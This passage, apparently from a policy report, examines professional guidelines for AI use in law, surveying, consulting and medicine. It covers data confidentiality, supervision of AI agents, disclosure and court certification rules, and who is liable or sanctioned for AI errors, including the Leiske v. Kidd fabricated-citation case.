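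The ABA's rule is more practical because it requires consent only for the tools most likely to leak data. If a firm buys a version that doesn't learn from its data, it can use the tool without asking every client, and clients who do receive a request have reason to read it. The weakness is that lawyers have to know how the tool handles data. California's guidance warns them not to rely on general marketing assurances and notes that a user may accept a product's terms just by using it.

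ICMCI relies more on contracts. Consultants may not enter confidential client information into a tool whose provider could reuse, store or expose it, unless contractual and technical safeguards prevent that. They should also obtain explicit agreement for sensitive uses, such as profiling people. RICS reports that insurers also increasingly require business versions of AI tools, which protect data better than the public ones.

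Most professional bodies would do well to combine these rules. Firms would use only tools with adequate contractual safeguards, check the safeguards before uploading anything, and ask for specific consent when a risk remains that the client would not expect. If every job required a consent form, clients would soon sign the forms without reading them.

### AI agents

An AI agent can need wide access to do a trivial job. The Florida Bar's proposed advisory opinion, quoted in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026), describes an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar and might review the lawyer's emails, record and transcribe meetings, notify attendees and develop agendas. Judged by its output, this use is as incidental as booking a room, but the agent has read the firm's confidential correspondence to produce the calendar.

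The California Supreme Court asked the State Bar to consider covering AI agents in the comments on the conduct rules, but the State Bar put its limits on agents in the advisory Practical Guidance instead. The guidance tells lawyers to limit which emails, client files and other systems an agent can reach, since a badly configured agent could carry information from one client's matter into another's. It says lawyers must not let an agent send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. They also must not let it make substantive legal decisions, give legal advice or prepare and file court documents without "meaningful" supervision, and they must never allow AI to file documents autonomously or communicate with the court on their behalf. The more autonomy an agent has, the stronger the controls must be, and lawyers should reassess a system periodically, including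 when they give it a new kind of task.

These are sensible limits, but the guidance doesn't explain what counts as meaningful supervision of an agent that has taken three hundred steps overnight. Stephens, who works for Steno, a company that sells services to lawyers, focuses on this gap in criticizing the draft rule comments, which never mention agentic AI. Lawyers who check only the final document may miss errors in earlier steps, but if they retrace every step, they lose the time the agent saved. He also asks who counts as the supervising lawyer while an agent runs overnight, since California wrote its supervision rules for human assistants.

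Stephens quotes the March wording, but his objection also applies to the June revision, which refers broadly to "all aspects" of the use. One remedy he considers is an exception under which thorough checking of the final output would be enough. By his own argument, this would leave the hidden errors in place.

The gap in the comments may matter less than critics suggest. Comments are not grounds for discipline, so moving the limits on agents into them would mainly make lawyers more aware of those limits. The State Bar of California still has time to make this change, since its *Public Comment* page lists the AI amendments as open for comment until 12 January 2027. Other bar associations also address agents through guidance. Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01 applies existing duties to agents without creating new ones, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance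 for Lawyers* (2026). New York's guidelines include one on AI systems "authorized to act".

Practitioners lack a procedure for deciding what an AI agent may do. A guideline could have them write down, before an agent starts, which folders it may read, what it may change, whether it may send anything, and when it must stop and wait. For example, an agent working through a lease file overnight might have to stop if two documents give different rents. The surveyor would then resolve the conflict in the morning, before the agent used the wrong figure in a valuation. The surveyor would still have to check the finished work, because the agent could misread a document without producing a visible conflict.

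### Which uses to forbid

Most of ICMCI's prohibitions describe conduct that would be wrong even without AI. Consultants must not breach confidentiality, cheat in competence assessments, pass off work as their own or cause foreseeable discrimination. Only the ban on submitting unreviewed AI output as finished work is specific to AI. Listing the others still helps, because consultants can't then claim that nobody told them the existing rules applied to AI.

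Florida's proposal goes further than California's guidance. It says agents should never negotiate claims, take depositions (in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial), or do anything that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. The first two bans are clear, but the third is too broad to follow, because choosing which cases belong in a memo takes judgement and lawyers already use AI for that every day. A Florida Bar committee is due to vote on the proposal in the second week of December 2026, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

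Outright bans suit acts that are hard to undo, such as filing a document, making a settlement offer or signing a certificate. A lawyer can correct a bad draft before anyone relies on it, but cannot withdraw an offer the other side has accepted. Most other uses are better permitted with conditions, because a ban on a whole category of work will look arbitrary once the tools improve.

Clients can impose their own bans. Paul Beeston, the construction consultant on RICS's panel, said that some clients want firms to adopt AI faster while others insist on keeping it off their projects, although talking about data quality and security often reassures the reluctant ones. ICMCI requires consultants to follow such instructions, which a firm can do only if it knows which AI tools its staff use.

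### Staff who use unapproved tools

The Thomson Reuters figure of 35% for unauthorised use in tax and audit suggests that many firms don't know which AI tools their staff use. In RICS's spring 2025 consultation, 53% of those who answered used only generic tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot in their surveying services, and 36% used no AI. Only 71 people or organisations took part, and their answers don't show whether employers had approved the tools. But most of those who used AI used only products anyone can open in a browser, which a firm's purchasing checks may miss.

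Unapproved use undermines most of the safeguards described above. The tool is not in the register, nobody has questioned the supplier, and the firm may have assured a client that it would not use AI on the file. If an employee pastes a lease into a personal account, the firm may be unable to find out later what the employee disclosed.

Total bans probably lead some staff to hide their use of AI, since those who already find a tool helpful have a reason to keep using it. But there is little direct evidence of this. The 35% figure doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't separate firms that forbid AI from firms that just haven't approved any. A useful study would compare actual use at similar firms with and without bans, for example from network records, although those would miss use on personal phones. Surveys that ask employees to admit breaking a rule will probably undercount use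 at the firms with the strictest rules.

RICS chose not to restrict access heavily. When a respondent raised the idea of limiting AI tools to people with proven expertise, the working group called it impractical and inappropriate because use was already widespread. A guideline can instead forbid putting client data into tools the firm has not checked, and require firms to offer an approved alternative. It should also set a deadline for answering requests to use a new tool, because employees with work due will be tempted to use the tool anyway if a decision takes months.

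## When AI use must be disclosed, and to whom

Professionals should tell clients before using AI in any material way. Courts and other outside readers usually gain more from a signed assurance that someone has checked the contents than from a notice that AI was used. Existing rules often blur this distinction by relying on one general sentence, such as "We used AI to prepare this document", for several purposes.

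### Four purposes, four clauses

Suppose a surveyor plans to have an AI system summarise the forty leases in a shopping centre and then value the building from the summaries. To get the client's consent, the surveyor must explain the plan before starting, and the client must be able to refuse. To challenge the valuation later, the client needs to know which figures depend on the summaries and how the surveyor checked them. A bank that lends against the building may want to do its own checks, so it needs to know which parts of the work are AI output. A professional body that wants to deter careless use can require surveyors to sign a statement that they checked every break clause, which gives them a reason to do so even if nobody reads the statement.

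| Purpose | Who needs the information | When | What the clause has to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Client or patient | Before the use | What the AI will do, the main risks and a real alternative |
| Challenge | Client or patient | With the finished work, and later on request | Which parts depend on AI, how someone checked them and how to complain |
| Checking by the reader | Court, opponent, lender or investor | On delivery | Where the AI output is, in enough detail to test it |
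| Deterrence | The professional who signs | On signing | A specific statement about what they checked, with a penalty if it is false |

The line "We may use AI tools in our work" in an engagement letter achieves none of these. The client can't refuse a specific use of AI or tell which figures to question, the bank never sees the letter, and the surveyor has not promised to check anything.

### What clients learn under existing guidelines

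The RICS standard (Pullinger and Rowlands) has the most detailed rules. It requires firms to state in writing beforehand when and for what purpose they will use AI. The engagement documents must also say which stages of the work involve AI, what insurance covers it (if that information is available), how to contest its use or seek redress, and how, "if at all", the client can opt out.

Because of those last three words, a firm can comply by saying that nobody can opt out. Clients must therefore be told about the use of AI but have no right to refuse it. They can hire another surveyor before they sign, but switching is much harder if the firm adopts a new tool halfway through the job. Accurate notice is also difficult to give, because a surveyor may not know in March which AI features a software supplier will add by May. The safest course for the firm is to list every stage of the work, which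 gives the client no useful information.

RICS handles challenges better. Clients can ask for written information about the type of system, its limitations, the firm's enquiries before using it and the firm's decisions about whether its output was reliable. An owner who disputes a valuation could ask for the decision on the lease summaries and learn that the surveyor had doubts about three of them. RICS also requires firms to tell the client in writing, with reasons, when they decide that an output cannot reasonably be used for its purpose. This is less useful because, read literally, it covers summaries the surveyor has already discarded.

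ICMCI tells consultants to match disclosure to the significance and sensitivity of the use. When AI materially affects the advice, consultants must tell clients, in terms they can reasonably understand, what the tools do, what the main risks are, and what happens to their data. For personal data, profiling, automated decisions and other "high-impact applications", consultants should first get the client's explicit agreement, which should address how the client can withdraw it.

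This is closer to real consent than the RICS clause, but it ties consent to the wrong condition. A consultant should ask for agreement to use AI to tidy an organisation chart, because a staff list is personal data, but may only have to mention using it to forecast which product the client should launch. Whether clients would want to refuse depends more on the stakes than on whether a file contains names.

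The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 sets no fixed trigger for disclosing AI use. Lawyers must tell the truth if a client asks whether they used AI, and should consult the client beforehand if its output will influence a significant decision, such as whether to settle. The opinion's reasoning is that clients would want to know whether their lawyer is exercising independent judgement or deferring to a tool. This explains well why disclosure matters, but it leaves each lawyer to decide what counts as significant. RICS's rule is cruder but much easier to enforce, because a disciplinary panel can see at once whether a written notice exists.

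### Health disclosure laws

California's Assembly Bill 3030 has applied since 1 January 2025 to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it, along with clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the start of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat, and be spoken at both the start and the end of an audio message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

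Messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed are also exempt from disclosure. This exemption gives clinics a reason to have a provider read each message, and it spares patients a warning on every reply their own doctor has approved. But it depends on review being effective, which the dermatology experiment gives reason to doubt. A doctor with sixty AI-drafted replies to clear at the end of a shift can meet the exemption by reading each one quickly, leaving patients with neither a careful check nor a warning.

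By contrast, Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients, even though they must also review the records it creates. The California law mainly concerns who is communicating with the patient, while the Texas law concerns how the doctor reached a conclusion. A medical body may need rules on both, as the Medical Council of New Zealand has with its separate consent requirements for recording and for diagnosis.

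### What courts require

A court needs to be able to rely on what lawyers file. Unlike a client, it has no interest in consenting to the use of AI. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an interim report by the Civil Justice Council of England and Wales, finds no consensus among the rules it collects from several countries. The table compares some of these rules with more recent American ones.

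| Court | What the person filing must state or do |
|---|---|
| Northern District of Texas | Disclose on the first page of a brief that generative AI helped prepare it, and identify the parts if the judge asks |
| Judge Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | Disclose the use, the exact portions, the tool and how they used it, and certify that they verified every citation |
| New South Wales | State that AI did not generate the content of an affidavit or witness statement; for written submissions that used AI, verify that citations exist, are accurate and are relevant |
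| Singapore | Nothing at the outset, but the court may ask for a declaration that they followed its guidance |
| Connecticut | Verify independently all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produced |
| Florida, since June 2026 | Represent that the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited, whether or not AI was involved |

The first three parts of Judge Arteaga's order require disclosures that help the judge see which passages to check. The fourth is meant to deter careless use of AI by making the lawyer certify that those passages have already been checked. The disclosures add little if the certification is true, and a lawyer who certifies falsely has probably not marked the AI passages carefully either.

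Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a duty that covers evidence as well as law, but only when generative AI produced the material. Breaching the duty can bring sanctions that end a case.

Florida started with local orders and then abandoned them. Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit (2026) required people to certify that they had independently verified every factual assertion, authority and citation. The Fifteenth Judicial Circuit also required them to name the tool. In an administrative order, the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) called such local orders reasonable but said they had created a "patchwork" of differing duties. Lawyers who practised in several circuits had to keep track of each circuit's duties.

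The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration* (2026), issued on 28 May, requires everyone who signs a filing to represent that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This statewide rule overrides the local orders that required AI disclosures or certifications, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026). The Court adopted the rule without consulting anyone beforehand, brought it into force on 15 June and invited comments for 75 days from the date of its opinion.

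The rule covers lawyers and people who represent themselves, and the ABA Journal lists reprimand, dismissal and attorney fees among the possible sanctions. Because the required statement doesn't mention AI, nobody has to define AI or decide whether a spell-checker counts. The rule also applies to false citations that have nothing to do with AI. Lawyers who used AI carefully make the same statement as everyone else, so being honest doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

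Unlike the Eighteenth Circuit's certificate, the simpler statewide sentence does not cover facts, only legal authorities. If an AI system invents a line in a medical record and a lawyer quotes it, the court must rely on the older, vaguer representation that there are good grounds for the document. It is also unclear whether a lawyer "accurately cites" a real case if the brief misstates its content. A body that borrows Florida's wording should add that each source supports the point for which it is cited.

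### The Civil Justice Council's proposals and final report

In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council proposed that written arguments and statements of case (the documents that set out each side's claim or defence) should need no AI declaration if they bear the name of a lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them. Its working group reasoned that AI is becoming so embedded in legal software that lawyers may soon find it hard to say when they have used it, and that a declaration might only lead to more questions and delay.

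The group treated trial witness statements differently because they are supposed to be in the witness's own words. It proposed that the lawyer declare that AI had not generated the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. If a witness says a van was "going a bit fast" and software changes this to "travelling at excessive speed", the evidence has changed. Experts, who may legitimately use AI in their analysis, would explain what they had used it for and name the tools. Administrative uses such as transcription and spell-checking would be exempt.

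Respondents disagreed about when to require declarations of AI use. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, quoted in Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"*, warned of "satellite litigation", or disputes about the declaration instead of the case. The Association of Costs Lawyers, in *All court documents should include declaration on use of AI*, wanted declarations on every court document, whether from lawyers, unrepresented people or unregulated costs drafters. By July, the working group reported "a high degree of alignment" that professional duties were enough for documents lawyers are responsible for, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026). Respondents still disagreed about witness statements.

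The final report, published at the end of October 2026, kept most of this structure. It makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (2026). Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in their own documents or, as a general rule, name their tools. The interim report had suggested that naming tools could imply that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the software. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, notes that the group also decided against making parties ask permission to use AI.

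The February draft had the lawyer make the declaration for witness statements, but the witness would now make it. The witness would also now declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content, as quoted in Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The group said it cared about the result of using AI, not the use itself.

Both changes create problems. A witness may not know what the solicitor's software did to the draft, so the solicitor will have to find out and explain it before the witness can honestly sign. "Influenced" is also very broad. February's list of verbs was clumsier but clearer about what to avoid. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* worry that the new word could cover routine preparation and research. A witness who asks a chatbot what date Easter fell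 on in 2023, and then writes that the meeting was on the following Tuesday, has arguably let AI influence the substance.

A criminal appeal reported in July suggests that the AI material itself can sometimes be more useful to a court than a declaration about it. The only prosecution witness in a rape trial had used AI to prepare, and their phone held a list of cross-examination questions with suggested answers. The trial judge treated this as coaching and stopped the case. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, reasoning that coaching usually happens in private, but here the jury could see the whole document and judge the witness's answers against it. The court still said that witnesses should be firmly discouraged from preparing with AI.

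The final report recommends that expert witnesses declare when AI has generated or influenced the substance of their reports, with enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. The argument for disclosing AI use to a reader is strongest here, because an opposing expert has both the skill and the motive to use the information. There is also a practical need, since 20% of the 525 expert witnesses in a 2025 survey by the training company Bond Solon, cited in the interim report, had used AI in that role. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a judge has already told experts to be open about it.

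The recommendations are now with the committee that writes the civil procedure rules for England and Wales. Northern Ireland has already issued a direction. *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland's new AI Practice Direction* (Keers, 2026) reports that it was signed on 23 November and applies from 6 January 2027, including to cases already under way. People who prepare pleadings and submissions must verify them, while witnesses and experts make declarations. Keers, a barrister, approves of much of the direction but objects that people without lawyers have the same duties and may not have the means to meet them.

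### Disclosure and trust

The best-known evidence on how people react to disclosure is *The transparency dilemma* (2025) by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people had less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who did not. Trust fell by about 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, by 18% when investors learned a firm had used it in advertisements, and by 20% when clients learned a graphic designer had used it.

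The loss of trust persisted across different wordings of the disclosure, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people with a favourable view of technology. Trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the use. Schilke and Reimann attribute the effect to reduced legitimacy, because people see AI use as a departure from how the work ought to be done.

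These results are consistent, but most participants were judging strangers in short scenarios. A client of ten years has other evidence about their accountant. The results also depend on the comparison group, who were told nothing about AI and probably assumed none was used. That assumption is harder to hold at the end of 2026, when most lawyers and doctors have used AI at work.

Other research suggests that the penalty depends on the audience. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), Reif, Larrick and Soll found that people judged colleagues who used AI to be lazier and less competent. But managers who often used AI did not hold it against job candidates, and the penalty shrank when AI clearly suited the task. Cavalier and colleagues (2025) found in a survey experiment on AI-drafted replies to patients' messages that disclosure lowered satisfaction only slightly,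 and most patients remained satisfied. A professional body should therefore expect some loss of trust, probably smaller among clients who use AI themselves, and should not rely on the exact percentages from 2025.

### Disclosure and over-reliance

No published study appears to show that disclosure reduces over-reliance, and there is some reason to doubt that it would. The physicians in the dermatology experiment and the Pakistani trial all knew they were reading AI advice and still accepted wrong answers. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice still misled physicians when it was labeled as coming from AI. A reader who learns that AI helped with a report knows no more than those physicians did.

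Lower trust would help only if clients mainly doubted the parts of the work that were wrong. A general notice lowers trust in everything, so a client may doubt a sound valuation as much as a faulty one. This can lead people to discount good advice, as the experienced Dutch auditors did when the advice was based on AI.

Disclosure can make the person giving advice less careful. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. The experiment concerned conflicts of interest, not AI, but the same thing could happen if a consultant feels that disclosing AI use on the first page makes the reader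 responsible for any errors.

Certification might work better because it targets the person who can still fix the error, but this hasn't been tested directly either. Florida's circuits had different requirements until June 2026, so researchers could compare how often fabricated citations appeared in each circuit before and after the statewide rule. They would have to account for the possibility that courts with more fabricated citations were the first to issue orders.

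### Whether disclosure rules punish honest people

The objection is that a careful lawyer who discloses AI use loses some of the client's trust and perhaps the next job, while a careless one who says nothing usually goes undetected. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure does more damage than disclosure, but that doesn't answer the objection, because exposure is uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure lowers trust by ten points and exposure lowers it by twenty. Hiding the use then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half, and for competent work that chance is probably far below half.

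The standard reply is that clients are entitled to know, even if disclosure harms the professional. The trust experiments strengthen this reply. If people think differently of a designer or a professor after learning that they used AI, the information matters to them, and a professional who withholds it to avoid that reaction is profiting from the client's mistaken belief. Clients also pay for judgement and often for time, so someone billed by the hour has a clear interest in knowing that a tool did most of the drafting.

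The argument that clients are entitled to know about AI use because they care about it is convincing for material uses, where AI can change what the client receives. It is weak for incidental uses such as correcting punctuation, which few clients would want disclosed. People care about some things that don't affect the quality of the work, and they can't be entitled to know all of them. The argument also has little force in court, since a judge is entitled to accurate citations but gains almost nothing from knowing how the lawyer found them.

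A professional body can reduce the unfairness while still requiring disclosure. If it makes every member give the same kind of statement in the same place, a client comparing three firms will see one from each and can compare their checks instead. Random file audits would make members who stay silent more likely to be caught. The body should also penalize silence separately from bad work, so that members who make no errors still have a reason to disclose.

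### A model clause

The following clause starts with notice, because clients need it in every case, and then covers consent, challenge and deterrence. It does not require members to mark the AI output for outside readers, who get a signed assurance about the sources. A lender that wants to test the AI output itself would have to ask where it is.

> Before using AI in a material way, the member must tell the client in writing which part of the work it will affect and how a person will check the result. If the use would put confidential information at risk, or the client would not reasonably expect it, the member must first get the client's agreement. On request, the member must explain in writing what checks they made, what they found and how the client can complain. Anyone who signs a document for a court or other third party confirms that every source cited in it exists and supports the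 point it is cited for.

The term "material use" excludes spell-checking and room bookings. The notice can be an email sent when the plan becomes clear, so a surveyor does not have to predict months in advance what the software will do. The clause requires the notice to say which part of the work uses AI and how it is checked, because clients can use this information to question a figure that came from a summary or pay for a fuller check. The notice does not have to name the tool, since the name means little to most clients and may change with the next update, but a client who is worried about data can still ask for it.

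The clause requires a client's agreement only for uses that are risky or would surprise the client, so that clients have a reason to read the request. If the client refuses, the member has to do that part without AI or turn down the work. The clause doesn't oblige every firm to offer an AI-free service, since some could not do so at a price anyone would pay. A medical body would need to add an exception for emergencies. It should also think carefully before copying California's exemption for reviewed messages, because a patient who knows about the AI may catch something the reviewer missed.

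A member can give an explanation on request only if they have kept a record, which is another reason for the written decisions RICS requires. The explanation includes "what they found" because a member could otherwise simply answer that they "reviewed the output".

The final sentence follows Florida's approach and does not mention AI. It includes "supports the point made" because a real case cited for something it doesn't support is harder to catch than an invented one, and the signer can only confirm that support by reading the source. "Other third party" extends the duty beyond lawyers. Had it applied to Deloitte's review for the Australian government, whoever signed the report would have had to look up the references that academics later checked. Court rules may still require witnesses and experts to make a declaration about AI, but those rules change too often for a professional body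 to copy them into its own clause.

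## Who answers for work done with AI

A professional who delivers work answers for it, however much of it an AI system produced. Existing guidelines share this rule, but it is harder to apply when several people handled the work, or when the person who signed it had no real chance to find an error in it.

Under ICMCI's code, any consultant who "presents, delivers or relies upon" an output that AI contributed to is responsible for it. If an analyst passes an AI forecast to a manager, who gives it to a partner to present, all three answer for it. The code also treats misuse of AI as a breach comparable to older kinds of misconduct.

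RICS requires a qualified, named surveyor to prepare or supervise the written decision on whether an AI output is reliable, and to accept responsibility for using it, according to CMS's *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026). A client with a complaint then knows whom to ask, and the surveyor knows before signing that they will have to answer. However, everyone else on the job may become less careful. A professional body could avoid this by making one named person responsible for the whole output while keeping the others responsible for the parts they prepared.

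One party often faces the penalty for an error while another pays for the loss. Courts and disciplinary panels tend to start with the individual who signed the work. A client who has lost money will usually sue the firm, because it made the contract and has the insurance.

### What a guideline can impose on each party

| Party | What a guideline can require | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Check the work, confirm specific checks and correct errors promptly | Make someone find an error that no reasonable check would expose |
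| Supervisor | Decide who checks what, allow time for it and confirm that it happened | Release the supervisor from duties that a court treats as personal |
| Firm | Keep policies, training and records, if the body regulates firms | Bind a firm that the body doesn't regulate |
| Supplier | Nothing directly, though members can be made to ask questions before buying | Make the supplier answer or accept liability |
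| Insurer | Nothing directly, though members can be made to ask what their policy covers | Make the insurer pay for AI errors |

ICMCI's principles are mandatory for certified consultants, but firms are only "expected to align" their policies with them, in proportion to their size and risk. A consultant could face discipline for a careless check while the firm that set an impossible deadline is held only to that expectation. RICS regulates firms as well as people. Pullinger and Rowlands require each firm's AI policy to set out the roles, responsibilities and liabilities of everyone who buys or uses AI. A body with no power over firms can partly address this by placing duties on the members who manage them, as lawyers' conduct rules already do.

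### Supervisors and people who sign together

Professionals remain responsible for work they give to a junior. In January, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) considered a memorandum in which the judge's staff had found hallucinations. The senior lawyer on the case responded by firing a new lawyer who had used AI in this case and at least two others. The court noted that the senior lawyer had not explained why she failed to read the cases in a document prepared under her supervision, or why she hadn't treated the mistake as a lesson. She had also not checked the citations before asking a local colleague to sign and file the memorandum.

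It is less clear whether everyone who signs must check everything. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers on one side had all violated Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authorities, but it set sanctions according to each lawyer's role. The local lawyer, who acknowledged that he should have checked the documents he signed, received a $1,000 fine, according to South Carolina Lawyers Weekly.

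ComplexDiscovery quotes a separate opinion from another case, in which Senior Judge Stephen Glickman takes a narrower view. He accepts that every signing lawyer bears some responsibility, but not that each must personally check every citation. He would have each associate answer for the citations in the section they drafted.

Glickman's approach is more practical, because if five people are all supposed to read every case, each may assume that the other four have done it. A guideline can require the supervisor to record who will read which source and get confirmation from each reader. But a supervisor who does this may still be liable, since some courts hold that the person who signs cannot delegate the duty.

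### *Leiske v. Kidd*

Delaware's Court of Chancery took that position in a case about the advancement of legal fees. The case also tested how far a firm's precautions protect it. On 22 January 2026, Richard Rollo of the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief containing fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented propositions of law. The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, described what followed in an order of 1 July (Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*).

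The other side reported the errors on 27 January. The next day, Rollo acknowledged using a generative AI tool to revise the text, attributed the failure to a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief. The corrected brief removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, a case about using company money for personal benefit, for the idea that fiduciaries, such as company directors, almost always have a financial stake aligned with the company's.

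When the other side objected again, Rollo insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments. He also complained that opposing counsel should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will rejected the complaint because there is nothing to negotiate about false citations. She also held that a lawyer cannot meet the duty of reasonable inquiry by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

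She ordered Rollo and the firm to explain themselves in separate affidavits. Rollo had to say who entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received and whether any lawyer had verified the cited text. The firm had to describe its AI policies at the time and how it had told the people on the case about them. The court's Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances, so the firm also had to show why it should not be held responsible. Any firm could use these questions to check its own records before something goes wrong.

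Will's decision on sanctions followed on 13 November. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to help draft and condense arguments. He left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after their review.

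Since July 2025, the firm's policy had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy and completeness. More than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training before the filing. Will treated these safeguards as exceptional circumstances and did not sanction the firm. She ordered Rollo, who had by then accepted full responsibility, to pay the court $2,500 himself. According to a Law360 report quoted in Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, the reason was a lack of care in failing to verify the brief. Will saw no use in sending him on an AI ethics course, since he had already completed several and led training at the firm.

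### What the case implies for firms

The decision gives firms a good reason to write a policy and train people before an error occurs. But the firm's policy required a review that would have exposed the problem, and the person in charge of the subject skipped it. Other firms could conclude from the case that they have done enough once everyone has finished the training.

Courts have treated firms differently. In an order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a court spared a firm that had adopted its cite-checking policy only after the errors came to light, but had also paid more than $55,000 towards other parties' legal fees and investigated the lawyer's other filings. In Chicago, a judge ordered the firm Goldberg Segalla to pay $49,500 and its lawyer $10,000 over a motion that cited a fake case, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning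 lawsuit*. The judge also found that they had made false representations to the court, so the size of the firm's sanction doesn't show that he expected more of firms in general.

A professional body can ask for more than Will did, because it doesn't have to wait for a bad filing. It could require firms to show that people follow the policy, for instance by picking a few finished documents each quarter and asking who opened the sources. It could also be stricter about pilots, requiring someone outside the pilot to check any client work done with an unapproved tool. That rule would have applied to Rollo, and the training evidently wasn't enough.

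Guidelines should also cover what happens after someone finds an error. Rollo made his position worse with his correction, as LoDuca did with his lie in *Mata*. Brinsa describes a federal government lawyer who blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake and didn't mention AI. Investigators found that he had intentionally violated his duty of candour. The Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog advises lawyers to tell the court promptly, file a fully corrected version, take responsibility and explain how the mistake happened. It would also be sensible for someone other than the original author to check the correction against the sources, because the author has already misread them and has a motive to conclude that the argument still holds.

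### Who pays when a client loses money

The training record that saved Richards, Layton & Finger from a sanction would probably not defeat a client's claim for compensation, because an employer normally has to pay for its employees' negligence at work even if it did nothing wrong itself. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published* lists it among the subjects of a recent statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how existing English law applies to new technology.

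*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. Matthew Lavy is a barrister who sat on RICS's AI working group. The taskforce consulted on a draft early in 2026 and published the final version on 7 July (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind the courts (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), but judges may well follow it. In 2019, the High Court adopted the taskforce's analysis of cryptoassets within weeks of its publication.

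According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final statement leaves the draft's position largely unchanged, and existing principles of contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) will govern most claims. The final statement has more than the draft on non-delegable duties, for which a person stays liable even after giving the task to someone else. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* explains that an AI system cannot itself be liable because it has no legal personality, so a client has to sue a person or a company.

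The taskforce concludes that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. They may also be liable for doing a job without AI if a competent colleague would have used it. For example, if most surveyors used a tool to find break clauses in every lease, a surveyor who read forty leases unaided and missed a clause might have to explain why they didn't use it. Guidelines could influence these cases, because a court deciding what a competent professional would do is likely to look at what the professional body recommended. Drafters should therefore expect claimants' lawyers to quote any guideline that describes a use of AI as good practice.

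The taskforce also finds that developers of general-purpose AI models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream. Hallucinations are now easy to foresee, so this limit may not protect developers from every claim about them. But developers can still point to their warnings, their contracts and the professional who was supposed to check. Firms will probably get more from negotiating liability before they buy a tool than from suing afterwards. RICS's required question to suppliers about liability is therefore one of the more useful on its list.

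Professional indemnity insurance pays clients' claims for negligent work. RICS requires a firm's terms of engagement to state the extent of this cover for AI use, "if available". A firm whose policy doesn't mention AI can therefore comply without finding out whether the insurer would pay. The firm should ask its insurer whether the policy covers errors in AI output, whether it excludes tools the firm hasn't approved, and whether the insurer expects notice before the firm starts using AI agents. RICS and other bodies that set minimum terms for their members' insurance could also require that policies not exclude AI.

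CMS advises insurers and brokers to consider how the RICS standard affects risk assessment, policy coverage and the investigation of claims. Insurers may therefore read the required records more often than RICS's disciplinary staff do. If insurers charged more to firms that couldn't produce those records, they would enforce the standard even when nobody had complained.

### Whether accountability makes people check

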